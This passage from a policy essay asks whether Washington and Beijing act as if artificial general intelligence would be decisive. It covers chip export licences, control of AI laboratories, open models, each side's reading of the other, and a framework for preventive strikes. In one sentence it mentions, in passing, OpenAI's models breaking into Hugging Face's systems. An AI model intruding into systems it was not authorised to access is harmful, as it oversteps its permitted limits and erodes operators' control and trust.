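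By that standard, human command is an official position, but Rong and Hu's view of AGI is not. The two are compatible, because PLA Daily usually argues that only a person can bear responsibility for war, and that would remain true even if AGI made better plans than any general.

If the commission thought that AGI would be decisive, it might want officers to start preparing, and PLA Daily would be a natural place to tell them. But the commission might also keep quiet to avoid alarming the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 20 percent chance that the commission holds this belief. The observer sees a 90 percent chance that PLA Daily would publish as little about AGI as it has if the commission doesn't hold the belief, and a 50 percent chance if it does. The lack of coverage should then lower the observer's estimate from 20 percent to about 12. Someone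 who was certain that the commission would hide such a belief shouldn't lower their estimate.

Professors and engineers also write because they need publications, and researchers who work on swarms tend to consider them important. A large number of articles on one subject may therefore partly reflect which research receives grants.

Xi has also removed most of the commission's members since Rong and Hu wrote. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, its last two members with much operational experience. By August, according to Lim, the only members left were Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career in discipline inspection and never commanded troops in the field. The commission's view of AGI now depends mostly on Xi's, and the public record doesn't show whether anyone has presented Rong and Hu's argument to him.

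## Do Washington and Beijing act as if AGI were decisive?

Neither Trump nor Xi has publicly explained what would happen to the country that built AGI second. But both have had to decide which chips to sell or buy, which companies to trust and how much to spend. A belief inferred from such decisions is called a revealed belief.

Suppose a government was convinced that the first country with AGI would gain a decisive and lasting advantage, and that AGI was only a few years away. It would probably do most of these things:

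1. Take over the leading AI companies, or guard them as closely as nuclear weapons laboratories.
2. Deny its rivals advanced chips at almost any cost in trade or, if it was short of chips itself, get every one it could.
3. Concentrate computing power on one or a few projects.
4. Keep its best models secret.
5. Spend on the scale of a wartime project.

In public, neither government has gone that far on any of the five.

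### How governments treated the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. In its most expensive year it took about 0.4 percent of American GDP, and the same share today would be roughly $120 billion. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to wind its electromagnets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and the British also tried to buy up the world's known uranium, which was the nearest wartime equivalent to keeping chips from a rival.

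The secrecy was just as extreme. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee on waste in war contracts, began asking about a huge plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Truman did not get a full briefing on the bomb until 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president.

Other governments made similar sacrifices. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb, even though the war had ruined the country. China kept its programme going through a famine and after the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960. Its foreign minister, Chen Yi, said that China should build the bomb even if people had to pawn their trousers.

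Roosevelt was not certain that an atomic bomb would work when he approved the full programme in 1942. A fair chance of success and the fear of a German bomb were enough. A government could likewise start a crash AGI programme without being sure that AGI would be decisive. But Roosevelt was already fighting a world war, and the bomb accounted for less than 1 percent of US spending on it. A president with the same belief would find it much harder to start such a programme in peacetime.

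Poor security at AI companies and chip smuggling are weak evidence that officials don't care about AGI, since even the Manhattan Project leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

### American chips for Chinese companies

Chip controls are the best evidence that some American officials have acted on more than a general wish to lead in AI. The Biden administration cut off sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A few weeks earlier, Sullivan had said that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Chan writes that key Biden officials saw AGI as a race to the bomb, and that this later became a central reason for the controls. But an official who expected AI only to improve ordinary weapons might also have wanted a large lead.

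Trump has been much more willing to trade. In May 2025 his Commerce Department dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The department said the rule burdened industry, upset partners who had been given "second-tier" status and "stifled American innovation", according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. The administration had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with earlier limits, in April, but it relented in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

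In December 2025 Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Commerce Department rule of 15 January, changed how officials reviewed applications to sell such chips to China. They had refused almost all of them, and would now judge each one separately. Exporters had to certify that American customers wouldn't face delays, and they could ship China no more than half as many H200s as they had shipped to American users.

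The bureau explained that it wanted to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. That aim might satisfy someone who prefers a bigger lead but could accept a smaller one. It is a strange aim for someone who expects a six-month lead to be decisive, because the formula allows one more H200 to go to China for every two sold in the United States.

From December 2025 to May 2026 the department approved shipments of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on data that a House committee released. Companies had asked to ship more than 3.4 million. The approved chips would have been enough for four computers the size of xAI's Colossus, which was one of the world's largest AI computers in early 2025 and had about 200,000 chips of the same generation.

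The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says work with the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. His percentage matches the share of chips approved, but far fewer had been shipped. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told the committee that there had been "very few" shipments, although The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that he pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

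Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan and were subject to a 25 percent tariff, so the US government might have collected about $600 million. It would not have licensed the sales for that sum if it had expected the chips to end the country's independence.

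Trade and lobbying explain the sales better. Trump announced them after a summit with Xi, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for them for months. Officials also had a strategic argument. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, which would leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers. Someone who believed AGI would be decisive could still accept this argument if they thought the H200 was too old to help China win and Huawei was the greater danger. Acting on it would be a big gamble, since Chinese chips still can't match the H200.

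### The tightening of November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department moved the other way. Its new rule restricts sales to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Derek Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department wants to make it harder for companies in hostile countries to "train advanced SI models", where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence".

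The rule's title also refers to "American super intelligence technology", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Trump's September order renamed AI, so the department may only have been using the required term for it. The title doesn't necessarily mean that Washington is now trying to stop China from building superintelligence.

The administration was divided over chip sales at the time, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Bessent had challenged Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. There was also a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials were investigating for diverting chips to China. Officials therefore had political reasons to look tough, whatever they thought about AGI.

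On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing called "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He told the chairman, Tim Scott, that he now thought smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside. Scott wanted the door to China "slammed shut" and the key thrown away, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

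That is close to denying China chips at any cost. But Scott argued that companies should put patriotism before profit, and one can agree with that without having any opinion about AGI. Trump was more relaxed, posting during the hearing that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should carry on if nothing "important is found", according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

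### Chips that Beijing won't let in

Chan suggested in February 2026 that Americans could tell if Beijing was racing to AGI by watching whether it imported as many H200 chips as possible, brought computing power under central control and stopped its companies from giving away their best models. He saw none of this at the time.

He has been mostly right about imports since then. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not approve large shipments. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each but wanted far more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

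The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion of licensed sales had covered all those chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the usual price. Either many of them came from other sales or the estimate is too high. Even a much smaller stockpile would show that Beijing was keeping out chips its own companies wanted.

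Beijing's most likely motive is self-reliance. Officials reportedly told companies that they could use limited numbers of H200s for training but should run their finished models on Chinese processors, which gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a market. Beijing may also fear hidden controls in American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20.

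However, import figures may understate how much computing power Chinese companies have. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when the first H200s arrived in August, each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. A company can train a model just as well in a data centre in Malaysia, so Beijing could protect its chipmakers without giving up all the American computing power. Washington's November rule targets such offshore data centres.

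Beijing's caution over importing H200 chips is stronger evidence that it feels no urgency about AGI than that it doubts AGI would be decisive. A Chinese leader who expected AGI by 2028 and thought it decisive would probably have let the chips in and worried about Huawei later. But a leader who thought the same and expected AGI in 2040 might do exactly what Beijing has done, because by then the country with its own chip factories could be ahead.

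### Who controls the laboratories?

The United States has no government project to build AGI. The Genesis Mission gives scientists better tools, and the Energy Department's first investments in it, announced in December 2025, totaled about $320 million. Private companies build the leading models, decide how to protect them and sell access to the public.

Private involvement alone proves little, because companies did much of the work on the atomic bomb too. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant that Truman had asked about, for a fee of one dollar, but the government owned the plant and everything it produced. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment of its creation, even when a private citizen produces it. No similar law covers the design of AI models, and Trump's June memorandum only offers security help to companies that want it.

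The government came closest to taking control of a laboratory in its dispute with Anthropic. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but it refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry. He also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic replied that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger to it.

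In March the Pentagon chose the designation, and Anthropic sued. Hegseth pushed the company away, though he would have had every reason to take control of it if he had thought it might be about to build a decisive weapon. His choice makes more sense if he thought, as Sacks did, that rival companies' models were about as good. He may also have cared mainly about who decides how the military uses the software it buys. The designation does not seem to reflect a settled view that Anthropic was dangerous, because within weeks officials were working with the company to limit access to Mythos.

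Washington has been more worried about Chinese companies copying American models. On 8 September three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered this the main reason the Chinese had narrowed the gap.

The surest way to stop distillation would be to withdraw the best models from public sale, because anyone who can put enough questions to a model can distil it. The agencies issued a warning instead. Alibaba was also one of the companies for which the Commerce Department had approved 75,000 chips a few months before. Different offices handle spying and trade, and nobody seems to have made them follow a single view of how much harm Chinese progress would do.

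China's leading laboratories are private as well, though the Party has more ways to pressure them. In 2025, news reports described DeepSeek researchers who had to hand in their passports. In July 2026, officials discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence and limiting who may fund AI start-ups, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026). Such rules would protect a valuable export industry as well as a future weapon.

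### Computing power and money

Neither government has gathered its country's computing power into one project. In January 2025 Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. The money was to be private, and Google, Meta and others kept building their own data centres.

China plans to build a "nationwide integrated" computing network. Chan cites an article by Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, that describes it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres, many of them in inland provinces. Chan found no sign that Beijing was centralising computing power by taking data centres away from Alibaba or Tencent. Events the following autumn did not suggest centralisation either. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful graphics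 cards, at a total list price above $35 billion. Beijing also spread its H200 permits among several companies, whereas a planner who wanted one enormous training run would have sent all the chips to the same place.

Xi has invoked "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and a space rocket, as a model for national effort in technology, but he has not announced anything like it for AGI. Beijing's large funding commitments have put chips first, with a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) fund for the chip industry in 2024 and a 60 billion yuan fund for AI in 2025. The chip fund could be preparation for a long contest over AGI, but China would also need its own chips to keep making cars and phones during a trade war.

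American military spending is also weighted towards nearer-term technology. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For the following year it asked Congress for $13.4 billion for drones and other autonomous systems, about 17 times the combined maximum value of the four contracts.

These sums are far smaller than $120 billion a year, but the government has less reason to pay than Roosevelt had. No company in 1942 would have built a uranium plant with its own money, whereas four technology companies together invested at least $350 billion in 2025. That was more than 1 percent of American GDP, well over twice the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

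### Models that anyone can download

Beijing's support for open models was the strongest of Chan's three reasons for thinking that it was not racing. A government that expected the best model to win a war would not encourage its companies to let foreigners download their models. But open models are also the issue on which Beijing's position has become least certain.

In early July 2026, officials led by China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the companies' most advanced models. American models such as Mythos had added to Beijing's concern, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The limits might cover open models, might apply only to future models and might never be adopted. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*,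 saw the talks as a sign that Washington and Beijing increasingly regard their best models as strategic assets.

Less than two weeks later, Xi praised open source at the conference in Shanghai. Chinese laboratory leaders told visitors there that the government had not pressured them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The officials' plan may have already stalled, or may not yet have reached the laboratories.

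Limits on foreign access would not necessarily mean that Beijing sees AGI as decisive. Beijing might restrict a model that finds software flaws because criminals could misuse it, even if the model could never win a war. Chinese companies might also want to charge for models they now give away, and they have less reason to publish their work once they catch up, because open models have mostly been a way for followers to win users. Complete secrecy, with the best models withheld from Chinese customers too, would be much stronger evidence that Beijing sees AGI as decisive.

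Many Americans use open Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted them because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. According to The Record, the chairs wanted to keep these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up competing American open models. Responding to China's lead in open models by giving away better American ones is a sensible way to avoid dependence on China. It would be reckless if the chairs thought that a leading model was a decisive weapon, unless they assumed that open models would always stay well behind secret ones.

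### Three officials who would all leave the laboratories alone

The lack of a Manhattan Project for AGI doesn't show whether a government believes AGI would be decisive. An official who thinks AGI will be useful to armies but won't decide wars would oppose such a project this year. So would one who is sure AGI will be decisive but doesn't expect it before 2045, and one who expects decisive AGI by 2030 but thinks private companies will build it sooner if the state keeps out of their way.

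Chip policy distinguishes these officials better. The third official trusts the companies to build AGI but has no reason to trust them to keep chips from a rival, since Nvidia makes money by selling chips. That official would oppose the H200 sales if in Washington and demand every available H200 if in Beijing. The sceptic could accept either government's actual policy, and so could the official who expects AGI in 2045, because H200s will be worthless by then. Both governments' chip policies are therefore fairly good evidence that officials who consider AGI decisive and close have not been setting policy. This is much weaker evidence that no such people hold senior posts, since they could be there and keep losing the argument.

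Officials may also have no view on AGI, in which case their decisions don't reveal a belief about it. A licensing officer who approves 10,000 chips for Tencent has to check the forms and the end user, but the forms don't mention AGI. Several respondents to the IST survey thought that most of their colleagues in national security had barely considered AGI.

A secret project is harder to rule out. An H200 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need 70 megawatts, or perhaps 100 with cooling. China could hide a cluster of that size on a military base or beside an aluminium smelter. But it would be half the size of what xAI had running in early 2025, and the largest American data centres are now designed for a gigawatt or more. To compete with those, a hidden project would need the output of a large power station, and China would have to acquire a great many chips without anyone noticing.

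A secret AI programme would also need people, and a government that recruited its best researchers would leave a gap in the published research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed such a gap when American and British scientists stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. But the leading American AI companies have already stopped publishing much of their research to keep it from competitors, so a similar gap would be much harder to interpret today.

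## What does each government think the other believes?

A government's second-order beliefs about AGI, meaning what it thinks other governments believe, can matter as much as its own opinion. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing in physics journals and correctly guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb. Officials in Washington and Beijing now have to make similar guesses about AGI, with worse evidence than he had.

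### Why a sceptical government might still be afraid

Suppose China's leaders think AGI would be about as useful to an army as good radar, but believe the Americans consider it decisive. They should then expect the Americans to hoard chips, hide their best models and take risks in a crisis that they wouldn't take for better radar. China's leaders would have to prepare for this even if they were certain that the Americans were wrong. They might also want an AGI of their own for its effect on the Americans, who may back down if they expect to lose.

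Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that deterrence works better when both sides agree about what the weapons can do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he asks whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different ideas of how destructive nuclear weapons were. He also expects people who dismiss superintelligence as fantasy to support some of the same policies as people who want to win a race to it, because both groups want their country to stay ahead in an important technology.

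This makes ordinary industrial policy easy to misread. In 2024, for example, Beijing set up a 344 billion yuan fund for chips. To illustrate with invented probabilities, an American analyst might start with a 20 percent chance that China is racing to AGI. The analyst thinks China would be 95 percent likely to create such a fund if it were racing, and 90 percent likely if it only wanted chips for its cars and phones. The fund should then raise the analyst's estimate to just 21 percent. A colleague who forgets about cars and phones might think the fund was only 30 percent likely without a race, and would end up at 44 percent.

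### How two cautious governments could start a race

In the summer of 2026, the United States and China each took or discussed precautions that could alarm the other. On 5 June Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" and ordered a classified annex. A week later the Commerce Department put Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, under export controls that covered all foreigners, even those living in the United States. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), the department feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence users might obtain them. Anthropic switched the models off worldwide. In early July Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to China's best models.

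Worries about hacking are enough to explain what both governments did. But an official in Beijing who already suspected that Washington considered AGI decisive could have taken the events of June as confirmation, since the Americans had promised a decisive advantage, ordered a secret plan and restricted access to their best models. An official in Washington could have drawn the same conclusion about Beijing from the July meeting. Chan had suggested that Americans watch for this sign, China stopping its companies from giving away their best models.

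Suppose the exchange continued. To prevent theft, Washington moves its leading laboratories to guarded sites and tells their researchers to stop publishing. Chinese intelligence officers notice and report that the Americans may be close to something. Beijing puts its largest data centres under one office so that it can respond if they are. American analysts see China centralising its computing power, another of Chan's signs, and Congress funds the Manhattan Project for AGI that it did not fund in 2025.

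Each government in this account took steps it considered defensive, and each now has more evidence that the other is racing. Some of that evidence is the other government's reaction to those steps, which is easy to forget when reading an intelligence report. None of this required either government to believe that AGI would decide a war.

Better information has corrected such mistakes before. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than missiles. Tests of what AI can do are also imprecise. A photograph of a data centre shows roughly how much electricity it uses, but not whether the computers inside are training an AGI or recommending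 videos.

### What American officials say China wants

In December 2025, the Pentagon sent Congress its annual report on China's armed forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2025). The report found that Beijing had been catching up with the United States in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that it also found China was advancing its military AI programmes, partly by acquiring American technology. Smugglers had probably helped companies such as DeepSeek and Huawei get American chips for projects that might have military uses.

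These findings are about what China can do and what it buys. China would want the same chips for the targeting software that the PLA asks its suppliers for, even if it weren't seeking AGI. The findings are therefore weak evidence about whether it seeks AGI, and weaker evidence about whether its leaders think AGI would be decisive.

The American intelligence agencies were more explicit about China's aims. In their annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" and is getting people to adopt AI on a large scale at home and abroad. The date matches China's 2017 plan. A year earlier, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies had described a national strategy to become the "most influential AI power by 2030". That goal could be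 commercial rather than military, since a country can be the most influential AI power by selling the most software.

The agencies don't mention AGI in their section on AI. They claim that global leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", which is close to claim three, but they say nothing there that resembles claim four. They use stronger language about quantum computers, which they expect to give the countries that develop them early "an extraordinary technological advantage".

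The agencies may have left AGI out because the assessment mostly covers threats in the coming year, or because they discuss it only in classified reports. Still, they did not repeat Helberg's claim that China was racing towards AGI.

In the public assessment, they also judged that Chinese officials probably fear that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, will make Washington more willing to use force in a crisis. On AI, they wrote that China wants to lead and to depend less on the United States, but not what Chinese officials think the United States is trying to do with the technology.

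Politicians have been less careful. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* criticises Washington for often treating Chinese AI as a single state-run project. It says that Alibaba gave away its Qwen models to attract cloud customers, DeepSeek published its models to attract researchers, and MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. Someone who mistook these business strategies for parts of a government plan would overestimate how well organised China's effort is.

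Geopolitechs, whose writer has taken part in many discussions between Chinese and Western experts, says that China's official caution about AGI leaves an "information vacuum". Outsiders fill it with their own assumptions, and some wonder whether China is hiding a Manhattan Project for AGI.

### How Chinese officials and scholars read Washington

Chinese officials mostly describe American AI policy as an attempt to hold China back. When Biden restricted chip sales in October 2022, the Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. A few months later, Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. After the chip rule of November 2026, Xinhua put "typical economic coercion" in its headline. The American agencies consider this suspicion genuine and describe Beijing as "deeply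 suspicious" of Washington's intentions.

A Chinese official can believe all this without thinking that the Americans expect AGI to win wars. Countries have also tried to hold back their rivals' shipbuilding and steel industries.

Six researchers at Fudan's AI governance centre analysed Trump's June memorandum. They think Trump still wants light regulation for industry but is steadily bringing the leading laboratories under the control of the security services. They trace this through the Genesis Mission, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the two directives of June 2026. They see even the voluntary 30-day access to new models as a sign that companies no longer decide alone when to release them. They also acknowledge that advisers such as Sacks wanted to keep government reviews short.

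The Fudan researchers worry mainly about exclusion. Trump told the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI and the State Department to share the findings with allies. The researchers expect Washington to use this work to label some countries' technology as risky and rally its partners. The best models would then go to a trusted circle, and AI would spread in blocs. They also predict that faster American military adoption will pressure other countries to catch up. All of this fits claims one and two, and they never mention AGI.

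Other Chinese scholars fear something closer to a decisive advantage. Ding and Jiang warned that American AI could help to find and destroy China's nuclear launchers. The prospect of that capability would worry Chinese planners whether or not anyone in Washington believed in AGI.

Beijing could find evidence for almost any theory of what Washington believes, partly because views in Washington have changed. After ChatGPT appeared, many people in American policy circles accepted that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A Chinese analyst who concluded in 2024 that Biden's team thought this way would have been at least partly right. The same conclusion about Trump's team would have been much less accurate, because his adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving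 soon as a harmful distraction that events had disproved. Yet Trump himself proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a September 2026 statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

Trump's renaming of AI also creates a translation problem for Chinese readers, like the one Americans have with *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A Chinese analyst who missed the change and read that Washington wants to stop rivals from training "advanced SI models" could easily think the Commerce Department is worried about superintelligence.

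### Is the Chinese race to AGI a fiction?

In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the idea that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He writes that the story of a contest for world dominance started as a fiction and in important ways still is one, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He titled one essay *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

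Transformer's article, which draws on a research paper, reports that Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that talk most about AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The gap suggests that Chinese companies were not matching American spending. It is weaker evidence that they didn't want to, because some of the gap reflects China's shortage of chips and capital.

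The article also describes who gains from the story. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's Action Plan.

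This is a good reason to distrust the companies, but it doesn't show that they were wrong. Some of them probably believed what they said, as Rendall and colleagues allow. Other companies profit from the opposite story. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell chips to China, so it has an incentive to play down the danger of a race.

Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan made a similar argument, contrasting America's fixation on AGI with China's success in spreading AI through society. Researchers at CSET agreed that American companies focus too narrowly on large language models, but objected that China had not given up on AGI. The state-backed institutes and the March 2026 five-year plan support that objection. But Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about a race for lasting dominance, and a government can fund AGI research for decades without thinking it must build AGI first.

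His case is weakest on China's defence sector, because company accounts and public plans reveal very little about it. Rong and Hu's warning about an "AGI surprise strike" shows that at least two senior military scholars had considered the danger of such a strike, but it doesn't show that the PLA was racing to build AGI.

He is more convincing when he warns that the story could come true. Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. There is some evidence that such talk has done damage inside China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan, which begins by announcing a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Their opponents could now cite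 an official American document.

### What the two governments have told each other

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In the spring of 2026 the two governments were considering new official talks, with Bessent leading for the United States, Transformer reported. In a paper of 2 June, the historian Niall Ferguson counted two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and still saw "little sign" of an agreement on AI arms control (Ferguson 2026). The September summit and the "joint guardrails" of November followed. According to Bessent, both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions.

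Neither government has announced anything from these meetings that suggests Trump or Xi explained what he expects AGI to do, though they may have done so in private. Leaders can agree to keep humans involved without explaining their expectations, because one who thinks AGI would be decisive and one who thinks it would be only a modest improvement on existing software can both want a general to make the final decision.

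An explanation might not persuade the other government anyway. If Washington told Beijing that it didn't expect AGI to be decisive, Chinese officials would notice that Washington would say the same thing if it were ahead and did expect AGI to be decisive. IST's respondents, 54 percent of whom thought AI would raise the risk of escalation with China, would presumably be as sceptical of a Chinese denial.

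Some smaller clarifications would be easier to believe, because neither side would gain much by lying about them. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts that "Super Intelligence" now covers all AI, and explain what Trump meant by a decisive advantage. Chinese officials could say which meaning of *tongyong rengong zhineng* the drafters of the five-year plan had in mind. Honest answers would correct mistakes that an intelligence analyst might otherwise pass on to a president.

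Another gap, according to researchers at Fudan University, is that countries have no reliable channel for telling each other about accidents with military AI. If an American model broke into a Chinese military network the way OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have to work out whether this was a failed test or the start of an attack, and its answer would depend heavily on what it already thought Washington believed.

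## Would leaders who believed it strike first?

A government could be sure that AGI would be decisive and still leave a rival's AGI programme alone, because an attack might fail or start a war that was worse than losing the race. Burdette and Demelash try to work out when leaders would attack anyway. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms but depends heavily on what leaders believe about AGI.

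### What would tempt a government to attack

Their framework has four variables, which Clark quotes from the final RAND version:

1. The expected shift in the balance of power.
2. How well an attack or other preventive measure would work.
3. What it would cost.
4. How inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. This includes the fear that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

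Leaders' beliefs about AGI mainly affect how they expect power to shift. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and little reason to use force. If AI improves itself and changes the military balance within months, waiting looks much more dangerous. In the final version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and his co-author find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the changes to come quickly and the first country's lead to last. Such leaders would accept claim four, that the advantage would be decisive and lasting, and probably claim five, that AGI is close enough to justify drastic action.

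How well an attack would work depends on how the rival is building AGI. A few enormous data centres would be good targets, but bombing them would not destroy an idea that hundreds of researchers already know or a model that engineers have copied to another site. An attack would be most dangerous against a nuclear power, and the United States and China are both nuclear powers. The fourth variable explains why Washington would not bomb a British AGI project, even if it were certain that a British AGI would be decisive.

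The framework also implies that a country with AGI would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a country without AGI would be to attack to stop a rival from getting it. One likely reason is that the country with AGI could use it to plan the attack and defend itself afterwards, while a country that was behind would be attacking a stronger opponent. If so, the United States, which leads China by some months, might be more likely to attack China than China is to attack it.

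According to the final version, leaders would "roll the iron dice" only if they believed that the shift in power would be irrevocable and would leave them at the mercy of enemies who wanted to destroy them. They would also have to believe that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. Belief in claim four meets only some of these conditions.

### How strong would the belief have to be?

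A small example with invented numbers shows how the conditions interact. Let *b* be the probability that leaders give to a rival's AGI being decisive, and *L* the loss they would suffer if it was. Let *s* be the chance that a strike works, *k* the share of the loss that a successful strike averts, and *W* the cost of the war that the strike starts. Striking looks worthwhile when

*b* × *s* × *k* × *L* > *W*.

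In this example, the loss from a decisive rival AGI is 100 and the loss from the war is 40. The 40 could represent a 40 percent chance of a nuclear war as bad as losing the race.

| Situation | *L* | *W* | *s* | *k* | Striking looks worthwhile if *b* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strike has an even chance of working | 100 | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The strike is reliable | 100 | 40 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.44 |
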